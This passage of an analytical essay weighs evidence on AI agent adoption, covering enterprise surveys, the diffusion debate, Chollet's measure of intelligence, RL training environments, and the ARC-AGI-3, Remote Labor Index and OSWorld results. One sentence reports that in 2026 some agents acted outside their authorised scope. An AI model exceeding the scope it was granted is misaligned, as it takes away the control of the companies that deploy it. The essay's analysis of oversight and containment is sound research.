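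Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. This share is small partly because it is measured per action rather than per job, and an agent may look up many records before it sends one email. If jobs took an average of 25 actions, 0.8% would mean one irreversible action for every five jobs.

People had some role in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. If users supervised agents mainly because agents fail at difficult work, we would expect more involvement in the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also give them harder tasks. An agent that stops after every step may therefore be working on a simple task for an inexperienced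 user.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, exaggerates, since more than half of the calls came from other fields. Software's share of the jobs could be smaller than its share of the calls, because a programming agent may make dozens of calls to edit and test a few files.

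### Whether containment is the ceiling

A report by Infosys, an IT services company, and HFS Research, a firm that advises large businesses, concludes that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling" for AI agents (quoted in Das and Aryan, 2026, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*).

*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports a survey of 505 decision makers at large companies. Only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and only 16% said their security systems could readily handle the threats that agents pose. Asked about the biggest barriers to using agents more widely, 44% named unready data and infrastructure, and 39% named cybersecurity.

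These answers can't rule out model capability as a barrier, because none of the ten barriers in the published results concerns weak or unreliable models. The closest is "workforce anxiety or low trust in autonomous systems", which 27% chose. On a separate question about what kept leaders from handing over more of their own work, 40% said they worried that errors could affect customers, performance or compliance, which is at least partly a worry about what the model can do.

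The survey also mixed up what agents can do with what companies use them for. Daher and colleagues asked, "What best describes the current capability of your most advanced AI agent?" They report that 60% of respondents described simple, rules-based agents. That figure combines 29% whose agents carry out one task with 31% whose agents handle "multi-step logic", such as processing an invoice and sending it for approval. The respondents described the job their company had given the agent, not the limits of its model. An agent that handles multi-step logic might run on the same frontier model as Claude Code.

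Infosys also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells the reorganisation and integration work that companies would need if containment were the main obstacle, and HFS Research reports that Infosys began collaborating with Anthropic in February 2026.

Costa (2026), who works at another IT services company, HCLTech, defends a similar position in *The Deployment Wall*. He argues that the leading models score almost the same on public tests, so the choice of model rarely decides whether a project succeeds. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the models are good enough. If all five leading models misread one insurance claim in ten, the insurer is still limited by what the models can do, and switching between them won't help.

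Costa also describes six stages that an AI project must pass, from choosing a model to producing a financial return. He uses them to explain a finding by MIT's Project NANDA that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. If 40% of projects fail at each stage, only 0.6^6, or about 5%, survive all six. But the arithmetic would be the same if most of those failures came from unreliable models. Costa calls his work conceptual and the rates illustrative. He also acknowledges that model quality may matter more for small firms with simple data and few legal obligations.

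People who build agents tend to attribute the limits to the technology. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, they most often ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their main challenge. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, also blames the products. He describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website, though no security restriction prevented it from doing so.

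Executives and developers may simply see different obstacles, since executives hear about requests for access and developers see the failed runs. Both kinds of limit can also apply to one agent. Suppose the shop's finance department would allow automatic refunds of up to $100, but the model is accurate enough for refunds of up to $500. A better model would not raise the limit, because the department's rule sets it. If the model were accurate enough only for refunds of up to $50, relaxing the rule would not help. Which limit is lower will vary between tasks, so a single answer for all large companies is unlikely to be right.

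In 2026, some agents also acted outside their authorised scope, which gave firms a reason to restrict even capable systems. Companies that respond this way might tighten their limits as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it exceeds its scope. One software executive told Das and Aryan that an agent should take some actions directly, ask for confirmation before others, and have no access to the rest. Another said most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now. A company that follows this advice will have a narrow agent running on a weak model, so its experience will provide very little evidence about the strongest models.

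### How many firms use AI

In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, one of the broadest measures of AI adoption, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. The survey asked the same question both times, but the question is about AI in general, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements could count as a user without running any agents.

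Large companies report much wider use. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. The 40% figure is consistent with the Census Bureau's 22% because most American firms are small and the two surveys ask about different things.

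"Scaling" doesn't indicate how much work the agents do, either. A bank that extends one invoice agent from its London office to its New York office could reasonably say it is scaling agents. Among the large companies that Daher and colleagues surveyed, 37% were only testing agents and 29% had them in limited production, while 28% of respondents reported no measurable value so far. None of the answers about a company's stage of adoption was that it didn't use agents, so the survey describes companies that had already started and can't show what share of all large companies use agents.

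Another survey suggests that companies using agents still supervise them closely. TechIntelPro's *Genpact & HFS Research* (2026), a reposted press release, reports that nearly 80% of companies require human approval for most of their agents' actions. Genpact, like Infosys, sells services to companies that want to use AI.

Small changes in a survey question can produce very different estimates of adoption. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology instead cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

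Counting users can also hide how little they use the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on his essay with Kapoor, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate the recent growth of coding agents. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, about half of a normal working week. Few of the adults in Narayanan's 40% would have used generative AI nearly that much.

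### The dispute over slow adoption

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and the changes in work that it requires. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its social effects into four stages: developers discover a capability, companies turn it into a product, individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws adapt. For the online shop, the language model belongs to the first stage and the refund agent to the second. In the third, employees learn which cases to leave to the agent. The fourth might include rewriting the returns policy and deciding who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

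Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people still have to find a use for it. OpenAI's first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were more capable than the models most people were using. Nearly a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used a thinking model on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology.

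This is good evidence that a capability can go unused, but less clear evidence of an obstacle that lasts for decades. Use of the thinking models increased once OpenAI had ChatGPT choose between models automatically. That change overcame people's habits fairly quickly, and it didn't require institutions such as hospitals or courts to change their rules.

Air traffic control is a better example of a lasting obstacle. AI as Normal Technology points out that it still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Modern computers can display the positions of aeroplanes, so a lack of technical capability doesn't explain the delay. But air traffic control is one of the most safety-critical and centralised services in the economy, so a marketing agency is unlikely to take as long to adopt an agent.

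Patel rejects this kind of explanation. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled and experienced immigrants join the economy immediately and expects a true general AI to do the same. Patel adds that an AI worker could read a company's messages and documents within minutes and absorb what other AI workers had learned. Employers also struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could start another copy of a model they had already vetted. Patel concludes that companies are taking on few AI workers because the models lack important abilities.

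The comparison with immigrants is strong for work that a firm could give to a remote contractor. A shop can hire a bookkeeper in another country within days, without redesigning its accounts department. If an AI could do the same bookkeeping from the same instructions, the shop seems to have little reason to wait a decade before using it. The comparison is weaker for regulated work. A surgeon who moves abroad may spend years getting a new licence, even though her skills haven't changed. An AI worker would also lack legal capacities that an immigrant has, such as the ability to sign a contract or be sued for negligence.

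Using many copies of a vetted model also has a disadvantage. A bad employee makes mistakes at one firm, where colleagues with different habits may notice them. If a thousand firms run the same model, they may all make the same mistake at the same time. A careful firm might therefore reasonably test a model for longer than it would test a person.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with past technologies such as electricity, which firms had to reorganise themselves around, while Byrnes compares it with a worker who adapts to the firm. Today's agents are closer to the first, since people still have to prepare each one for its job. A system that could do that preparation itself would remove some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though it couldn't change the licensing rules for surgeons.

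Even if Byrnes and Patel are right, slow adoption only shows that today's models aren't equivalent to human workers. Most forecasters with short timelines would agree, but they expect the missing abilities within a few years. Today's adoption figures don't show how hard those abilities will be to develop. A hospital wouldn't hire a medical student as a surgeon in her first year or her last, so her not having the job reveals little about when she will qualify.

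Slow adoption so far also doesn't mean that adoption will stay slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies.

Patel's explanation implies that firms would adopt the technology quickly once models gain a missing ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that most of the delay would remain. Coding seems to support Patel's explanation, because use of coding agents grew very quickly once they became good. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

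But programming also has unusually low barriers to adoption. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, and they are used to changing their own tools. In its autonomy study, Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will follow the same path, since checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A better test would be a field where agents do the work well but firms can't easily check it or must follow strict rules. Rapid adoption there would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and a long delay would be evidence against Patel's.

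### AI revenue compared with wages

Patel also relies on comparing AI revenue with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. In December 2025 he wrote that the laboratories' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning about 10,000 times too small. He gives no source for the wage figure, but it is plausible, since the world economy produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that goes to workers of all kinds.

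However, he overestimated the gap, which was closer to three orders of magnitude than to four. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, one ten-thousandth of their wages is $3 billion. OpenAI alone passed $20 billion in annualised revenue during 2025, according to its chief financial officer (quoted in Sherwood News, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026).

The gap has narrowed since. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported OpenAI's figure in September, citing unnamed sources. At those rates, the two companies would together earn about $135 billion a year, or roughly one 220th of $30 trillion. None of these figures is audited. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue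 multiplied by 12, so it can exaggerate the yearly total if growth slows.

In the same essay, Patel predicted that by 2030 the models would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though without automating all knowledge work. If the reports are right, two companies had passed $100 billion by the autumn of 2026. Revenue has grown faster than he seems to have expected, which weakens it as evidence for his view. But $135 billion is still less than 0.5 per cent of the wages in question, so his broader claim that AI isn't yet replacing knowledge workers on a large scale still holds.

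A deeper problem with the comparison is that revenue depends on the price of AI as well as on the amount of work it does. If models did $3 trillion worth of human work, but competition drove the price down to 2% of what people would have charged, AI companies would earn only $60 billion. Patel himself expects competition between laboratories to stay fierce. Lower prices would lead firms to buy more, but revenue could still be far below the wages that the models replaced.

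Revenue can also overstate what agents do, because it includes chatbot subscriptions and money companies spend on experiments they later abandon. OpenAI's reported revenue more than tripled in under a year, while the share of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth over a similar period. Much of the new revenue must therefore have come from consumers, firms abroad or existing customers using AI more heavily. A programmer who runs an agent all day generates far more revenue than one who asks a chatbot two questions a week, but the Census Bureau would count each programmer's employer as one firm using AI.

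## Trained skills and the ability to learn new work

Patel attributes slow adoption to abilities that the models lack, most often the ability to learn a job while doing it. Developers can partly make up for this by training a model on the work beforehand. An agent trained on a hundred thousand spreadsheets may fill them in as well as an accountant, but need far more help than the accountant with a program that is new to both.

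### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they compared people and machines at chess or video games, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can make a program reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task. We can safely assume that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because the player wasn't born knowing chess and must have used a general ability to learn it. But a chess program's developers may have given it everything it needs for chess and nothing that would help with other work.

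Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Skill* is how well the system does the task after training. *Priors* are the relevant information it contains before it starts the task, and *experience* is the relevant new information it gets from practice. *Generalisation difficulty* is how much of a good solution is in neither the starting system nor the simplest solution to the practice cases. The full definition averages over many tasks and gives more weight to the ones people value.

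Chollet expresses the last three quantities relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Nobody can calculate that length for real office work, so the comparison below uses invented numbers for two agents that are equally good at spreadsheets.

| | Heavily trained agent | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Priors | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Experience | 0.25 | 0.30 |
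| Generalisation difficulty | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A company that only needs its spreadsheets done has no reason to prefer one agent over the other. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when the task is the whole goal. But a forecaster should expect the fast learner to cope much better with unfamiliar software.

The spreadsheet agent can also face different degrees of novelty. It needs only what Chollet calls local generalisation to process next month's sales figures in the usual layout. It needs broad generalisation to handle a firm that marks unpaid invoices by colouring cells pink, which the developers never foresaw. Planning deliveries in a program unlike any spreadsheet would come closer to extreme generalisation, which in 2019 Chollet found only in people and perhaps some animals. He also distinguishes what is new to the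 system from what is new to its developers. If a developer adds an instruction explaining the pink cells, the agent's later success with them partly reflects the developer's intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is just efficiency, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet himself doesn't claim that his definition is the one true one. A bigger difficulty for forecasting is that his measure counts priors against a system, while an employer doesn't care where an ability came from. A developer who somehow gave a system skill at nearly all cognitive work would have built something very capable, even if it acquired that skill inefficiently. Learning efficiency matters for work that nobody prepared the system for, so its importance depends on how much of the economy's work developers can prepare systems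 for in advance.

### How developers train agents for office work

Much of this preparation takes place in *RL environments*, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries different actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A spreadsheet environment might contain a company's accounts, tools for editing cells, a request for a cash-flow forecast and a program that checks the totals.

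*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that simulates the customer-support desk of a fictional computer-parts shop. It has more than 2,500 linked records of things such as customers, orders and warranties, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Specialists wrote the tasks and listed the criteria a good answer must meet.

During training, the model attempts each task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop, so that a return processed in one copy doesn't affect the others. A second language model checks each final answer against the criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

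One task shows the kind of habit this training is meant to instil. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's orders in November, using a search tool that returns at most ten results. It got exactly ten orders, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the complete list. A careful employee would probably have suspected there were more.

Building environments has become an industry, and Mehta and colleagues work for one of the suppliers, Surge AI. Another supplier, Labelbox, sponsored Patel's interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and advertised tasks designed by subject experts with adjustable difficulty. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of models' benchmark progress to the billions of dollars companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts for questions and worked answers. Such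 spending is close to what Chollet meant by buying skill.

But some skills are hard to train this way. In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that developers need both automatic scoring and a way to restart a task from the same point thousands of times. Restarting is easy with a folder of code but much harder with a shopping website, whose owner will notice a thousand bots using the checkout, so developers have to build copies of the site. Patel thinks this helps explain why agents improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at programming. Better coding agents might soon build the copies themselves, but nobody can copy an election or a court case and replay it a thousand times to see which decision determined the outcome.

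### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel argued that the labs' spending on training environments is evidence about when general AI will arrive. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he wrote, training them beforehand to use web browsers and Excel is pointless, and if they won't, general AI isn't imminent. People don't rehearse every program they might ever use, so he took the spending as a sign that the labs expect their models to remain poor at learning new work.

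Patel's example came from a dinner with a biologist who had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because it isn't worth building one training pipeline for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, when a person can learn each task from a short explanation.

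One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company, which can change from day to day.

The other reply is that the labs only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, which could then work out how to make models learn from experience. Patel called this "super implausible" in 2025. People had looked for such a method for decades, and he couldn't see how a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. He added that a lab trying to automate AI research would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides.

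Neither conclusion of the dilemma has to follow, even though its two cases, that models will soon learn on the job or that they won't, cover every possibility. Training models to use Excel isn't pointless if it earns a lab money for three years before its models can learn Excel by themselves. Such training may also help models that can learn on the job, just as school helps people who learn quickly at work. Training models to use PowerPoint may show only that the lab has customers who want slides.

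Training in advance may also teach models to learn on the job. Patel says the labs' big bet is that practice on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general skills, such as recovering from mistakes, and that they will then pick up whatever else they need within a session. On this view, the Excel environment mainly gives models more practice at working things out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a more mundane explanation in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. He says labs use reinforcement learning because it works, while learning on the fly doesn't yet, and a model's lessons might be lost anyway when a new model replaces it two months later.

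Patel has since abandoned the other half of the dilemma. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. His reason is essentially the reply he had rejected. He thinks AIs may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, because so much of that research produces results a computer can check.

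Patel's view of current models changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that they are still worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities. He points out that GPT-6 does advanced mathematics but can't be his video editor. He now believes that systems this uneven could still discover better learning methods, which would then improve AI in every area. He therefore no longer concludes from models' poor learning on the job that general AI is far off.

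The labs' purchases are weak evidence in any case. A lab that expected general AI in two years and one that expected it in twenty would both buy an Excel environment if it brought in more revenue next year than it cost.

### Whether trained skills transfer

If the labs' bet is right, practice in one environment should improve a model's performance in others. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this by changing the rules of a task after training. It compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

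In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions gave these new values. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass commands such as "north" and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. Each task had a text version and a version with images. The scores below are for the changed rules.

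| Task | Starting score | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Fine-tuning the model on examples with compass commands made it worse at relative commands. It had chosen the right relative command about 80% of the time before the training, and it almost never did afterward. A company that fine-tunes an agent on its current procedures could have a similar problem when the procedures change.

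Reinforcement learning helped every time, but the gains on the card game were small, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. The new rules also differed only slightly from the old ones. Counting a king as 13 is nearer to Chollet's local generalisation than to learning another job. Chu and colleagues used a fairly small model from 2024, with 11 billion parameters, and it needed some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning because it otherwise didn't format its answers consistently enough.

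Much of the difference between the two methods may come from the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also cites research in which fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning in some settings. The developer's choice of method is therefore not enough to predict whether the skill will carry over.

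Mehta and colleagues tested transfer between more realistic kinds of work. They trained GLM 4.6, a large open-weight model, on one pass through 1,000 tasks in their simulated computer shop, then tested it on 150 held-back shop tasks and on benchmarks made by other groups. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the original failures that training eliminated.

| Test | Before | After | Failures eliminated |
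|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back shop tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 15% |
| Customer service at another simulated retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% | 24% |
| Single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 24% |
| Several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 50% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 8% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these tests because it is the least like the shop. Its 108 tasks use 32 applications and include marking students' assignments and managing servers. The number of tasks that the model completed in all three of its attempts rose from 10 to 19, so it became more consistent as well as more capable. The model evidently gained some general skill in using software from its practice at a computer shop.

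The training taught the model much more about the shop, however. On the held-back shop tasks, the trained model overtook Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and scored about five times as high as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (7.2%). On Toolathlon, it ranked only between Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Anyone judging the model by its shop work would have expected far too much of it elsewhere.

Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment used one model and didn't include a cheaper or less realistic environment for comparison, so it can't show whether the quality of the shop mattered or any practice with tools would have done as well. Mehta and colleagues also break down the Toolathlon results by type of work only for the trained model, so it is hard to tell where it improved. The trained model did worst on tasks with the note-taking program Notion and on monitoring computer systems, and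 it failed each of those nine tasks at least once in three attempts.

Agents may handle a change of shop better than a change in the length of the work. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Recent models complete longer tasks than their predecessors, but that may be because developers trained them on longer tasks, not because skills carried over from shorter ones.

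### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles require only knowledge he thought people are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try moves, see what changes, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

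The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scores players on how few actions they need. It tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on games the foundation doesn't publish. The model scored 99.9% with different software connecting it to the games.

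That connecting software is called a *harness*. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model chooses what to write in the notes it carries from move to move. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and it compresses the record of the game when it gets too long instead of dropping the oldest part.

OpenAI had already found how much this matters with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to keep working out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and compressing old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output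 to about a sixth.

The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with March's 0.50%, since the standard harness treats all companies' models alike. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only the lower figure came from the standard harness. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the OpenAI harness with reasoning turned off, well above its best standard score. Astra should then have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of that gain presumably came from better access to the history of the game.

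*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software vendor Strands Agents, makes an even larger claim, that the company's harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is the vendor's own result, and a harness can do some of the problem-solving for the model. Still, a deployed agent may seem unable to learn only because the software around it discards its notes.

ARC Prize found that Astra, in the OpenAI harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before releasing the test, the foundation had expected that people would still use fewer actions even if an AI could finish the games. It now calls the result meaningful progress toward generalisation, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

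Chollet's own argument suggests another reason for caution about Astra's score. He wrote that a test of general ability should use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and that new examples of a familiar kind of task test only local generalisation. ARC Prize kept the test games private, but developers have had public examples of the format since the spring. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games, some of the score reflects that training rather than an ability to learn new kinds of task.

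The 62.7% run was also expensive, at $26,098. That would have paid human testers for about 2,000 attempts at a game, before bonuses. But Astra did very well by Chollet's narrower definition, which is based only on how much information a learner needs, not on the cost of computing.

The result seems to conflict with Patel's November claim that people master new video games much faster than current AIs do, but he probably has very different games in mind. ARC-AGI-3 gives the model each screen as text and waits for its move, while a commercial game may involve many hours of fast-moving images. OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, released after the model's training data ended. But the first *Slay the Spire* was several years old by then, so the model may have learned a good deal about how to play during training.

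Even if AIs completely mastered new video games, that might not help us tell whether short or long AI timelines are right. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AIs to be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, and such a system could presumably beat the games too.

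### What agents keep from their work

Astra's notes on a game help it finish that game, but they don't change the model. *Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Today's models mostly lack it because developers freeze a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Updating the weights on new material can also damage older skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A small example is the model in Chu and colleagues' navigation test that lost the use of "left" when it learned "north".

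Researchers disagreed in 2025 about how hard this would be to fix. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it was a major obstacle. Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected the labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought that matching people might take another five to ten years. In late November 2026 Patel was still saying that the models lacked basic learning abilities, so by his account Douglas's prediction had not come true.

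Developers may not need models that keep learning after training, because a model can learn a good deal from its *context*, the text available to it during a session. New employees often need six months to become useful, and optimists ask why a model couldn't keep six months of work in its context. Patel replies that it isn't practical to store an ever-growing record for every user, and that people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases. He also estimates that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, work from which the models learn almost nothing.

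He expects the benefits of learning from deployment to diminish as well. In another post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the next thousand would learn much less because they would mostly face the same problems.

Deployed agents retain some information. Within a task, a well-built agent keeps the conversation, its tool results and perhaps its reasoning. It can also save notes in a file or database and read them in later tasks. People can also rewrite its instructions, and most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed adapted their agents this way.

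Suppose the shop's refund agent discovers that many customers who report a dead kettle have forgotten the switch on its base. If the agent or an employee writes this down, every later session can use it. One advantage over human learning is that a single note reaches every copy of the agent at once. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz similarly reports that once he has worked out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved.

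A note works less well for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as sensing which angry customers will calm down if left alone for an hour. An employee might learn this from a few hundred conversations. The agent could store all the conversations, but it would need to find the relevant ones and draw the right lesson again each time. A developer could also train the next model on the conversations, but then the agent would improve when the new model arrived rather than while doing the job.

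Companies could measure how much their agents learn at work. A shop could leave the model, instructions and tools unchanged for six months, let the agent keep its own notes, and compare its error rate on similar cases in the first and last months. It would also have to check that employees hadn't edited the notes. If agents improved as much as new employees do, and did so in many kinds of work, Patel's main objection to today's models would be much weaker. His objection would be supported if many refund agents were no better in June than in January, even if they had handled refunds well from the start.

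## From bounded tasks to whole jobs

Agents that never learn on the job could still take over much of it if developers kept building new ones for new tasks. The online shop might add one agent for stock orders, one for supplier emails and one for advertising, until every item in an employee's job description had its own agent. Researchers have begun to test AI on complete projects as well as single tasks, and the scores differ greatly. There is also a theoretical dispute about whether doing many tasks well adds up to general capability.

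### Tests of tasks and tests of projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation blindly compared the models' products with the human one. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. That result is more than a year old, so it probably understates what current models can do.

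GDPval's requests contain all the background a worker needs, and the model submits its work once, without asking questions or making revisions. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI left out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. Performance fell when they gave the models less background. GDPval therefore covers the part of a job that begins after somebody has worked out what to do.

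*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested complete projects instead. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and included floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D product designs. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, earning $1,720 of a possible $143,991.

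Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted or empty files, and 36% were incomplete. One video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase comes from a better set-up. The newer models could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticised each deliverable and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had $150 per project, three times the others' budget. The source of the improvement doesn't matter to a client, but a forecaster who attributed all of it to better models would overestimate their progress.

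*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests 108 computer workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent files an expense claim in an old company portal. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and recover an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email changes the task halfway through. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask.

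At the benchmark's launch in June, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of these workflows. It earned 54.8% of the available credit, since each workflow has about 27 checkpoints and an agent can pass some of them without finishing. It must therefore have averaged about 43% on the workflows it failed. A partly completed expense claim is useful only if an employee can easily take over where the agent stopped.

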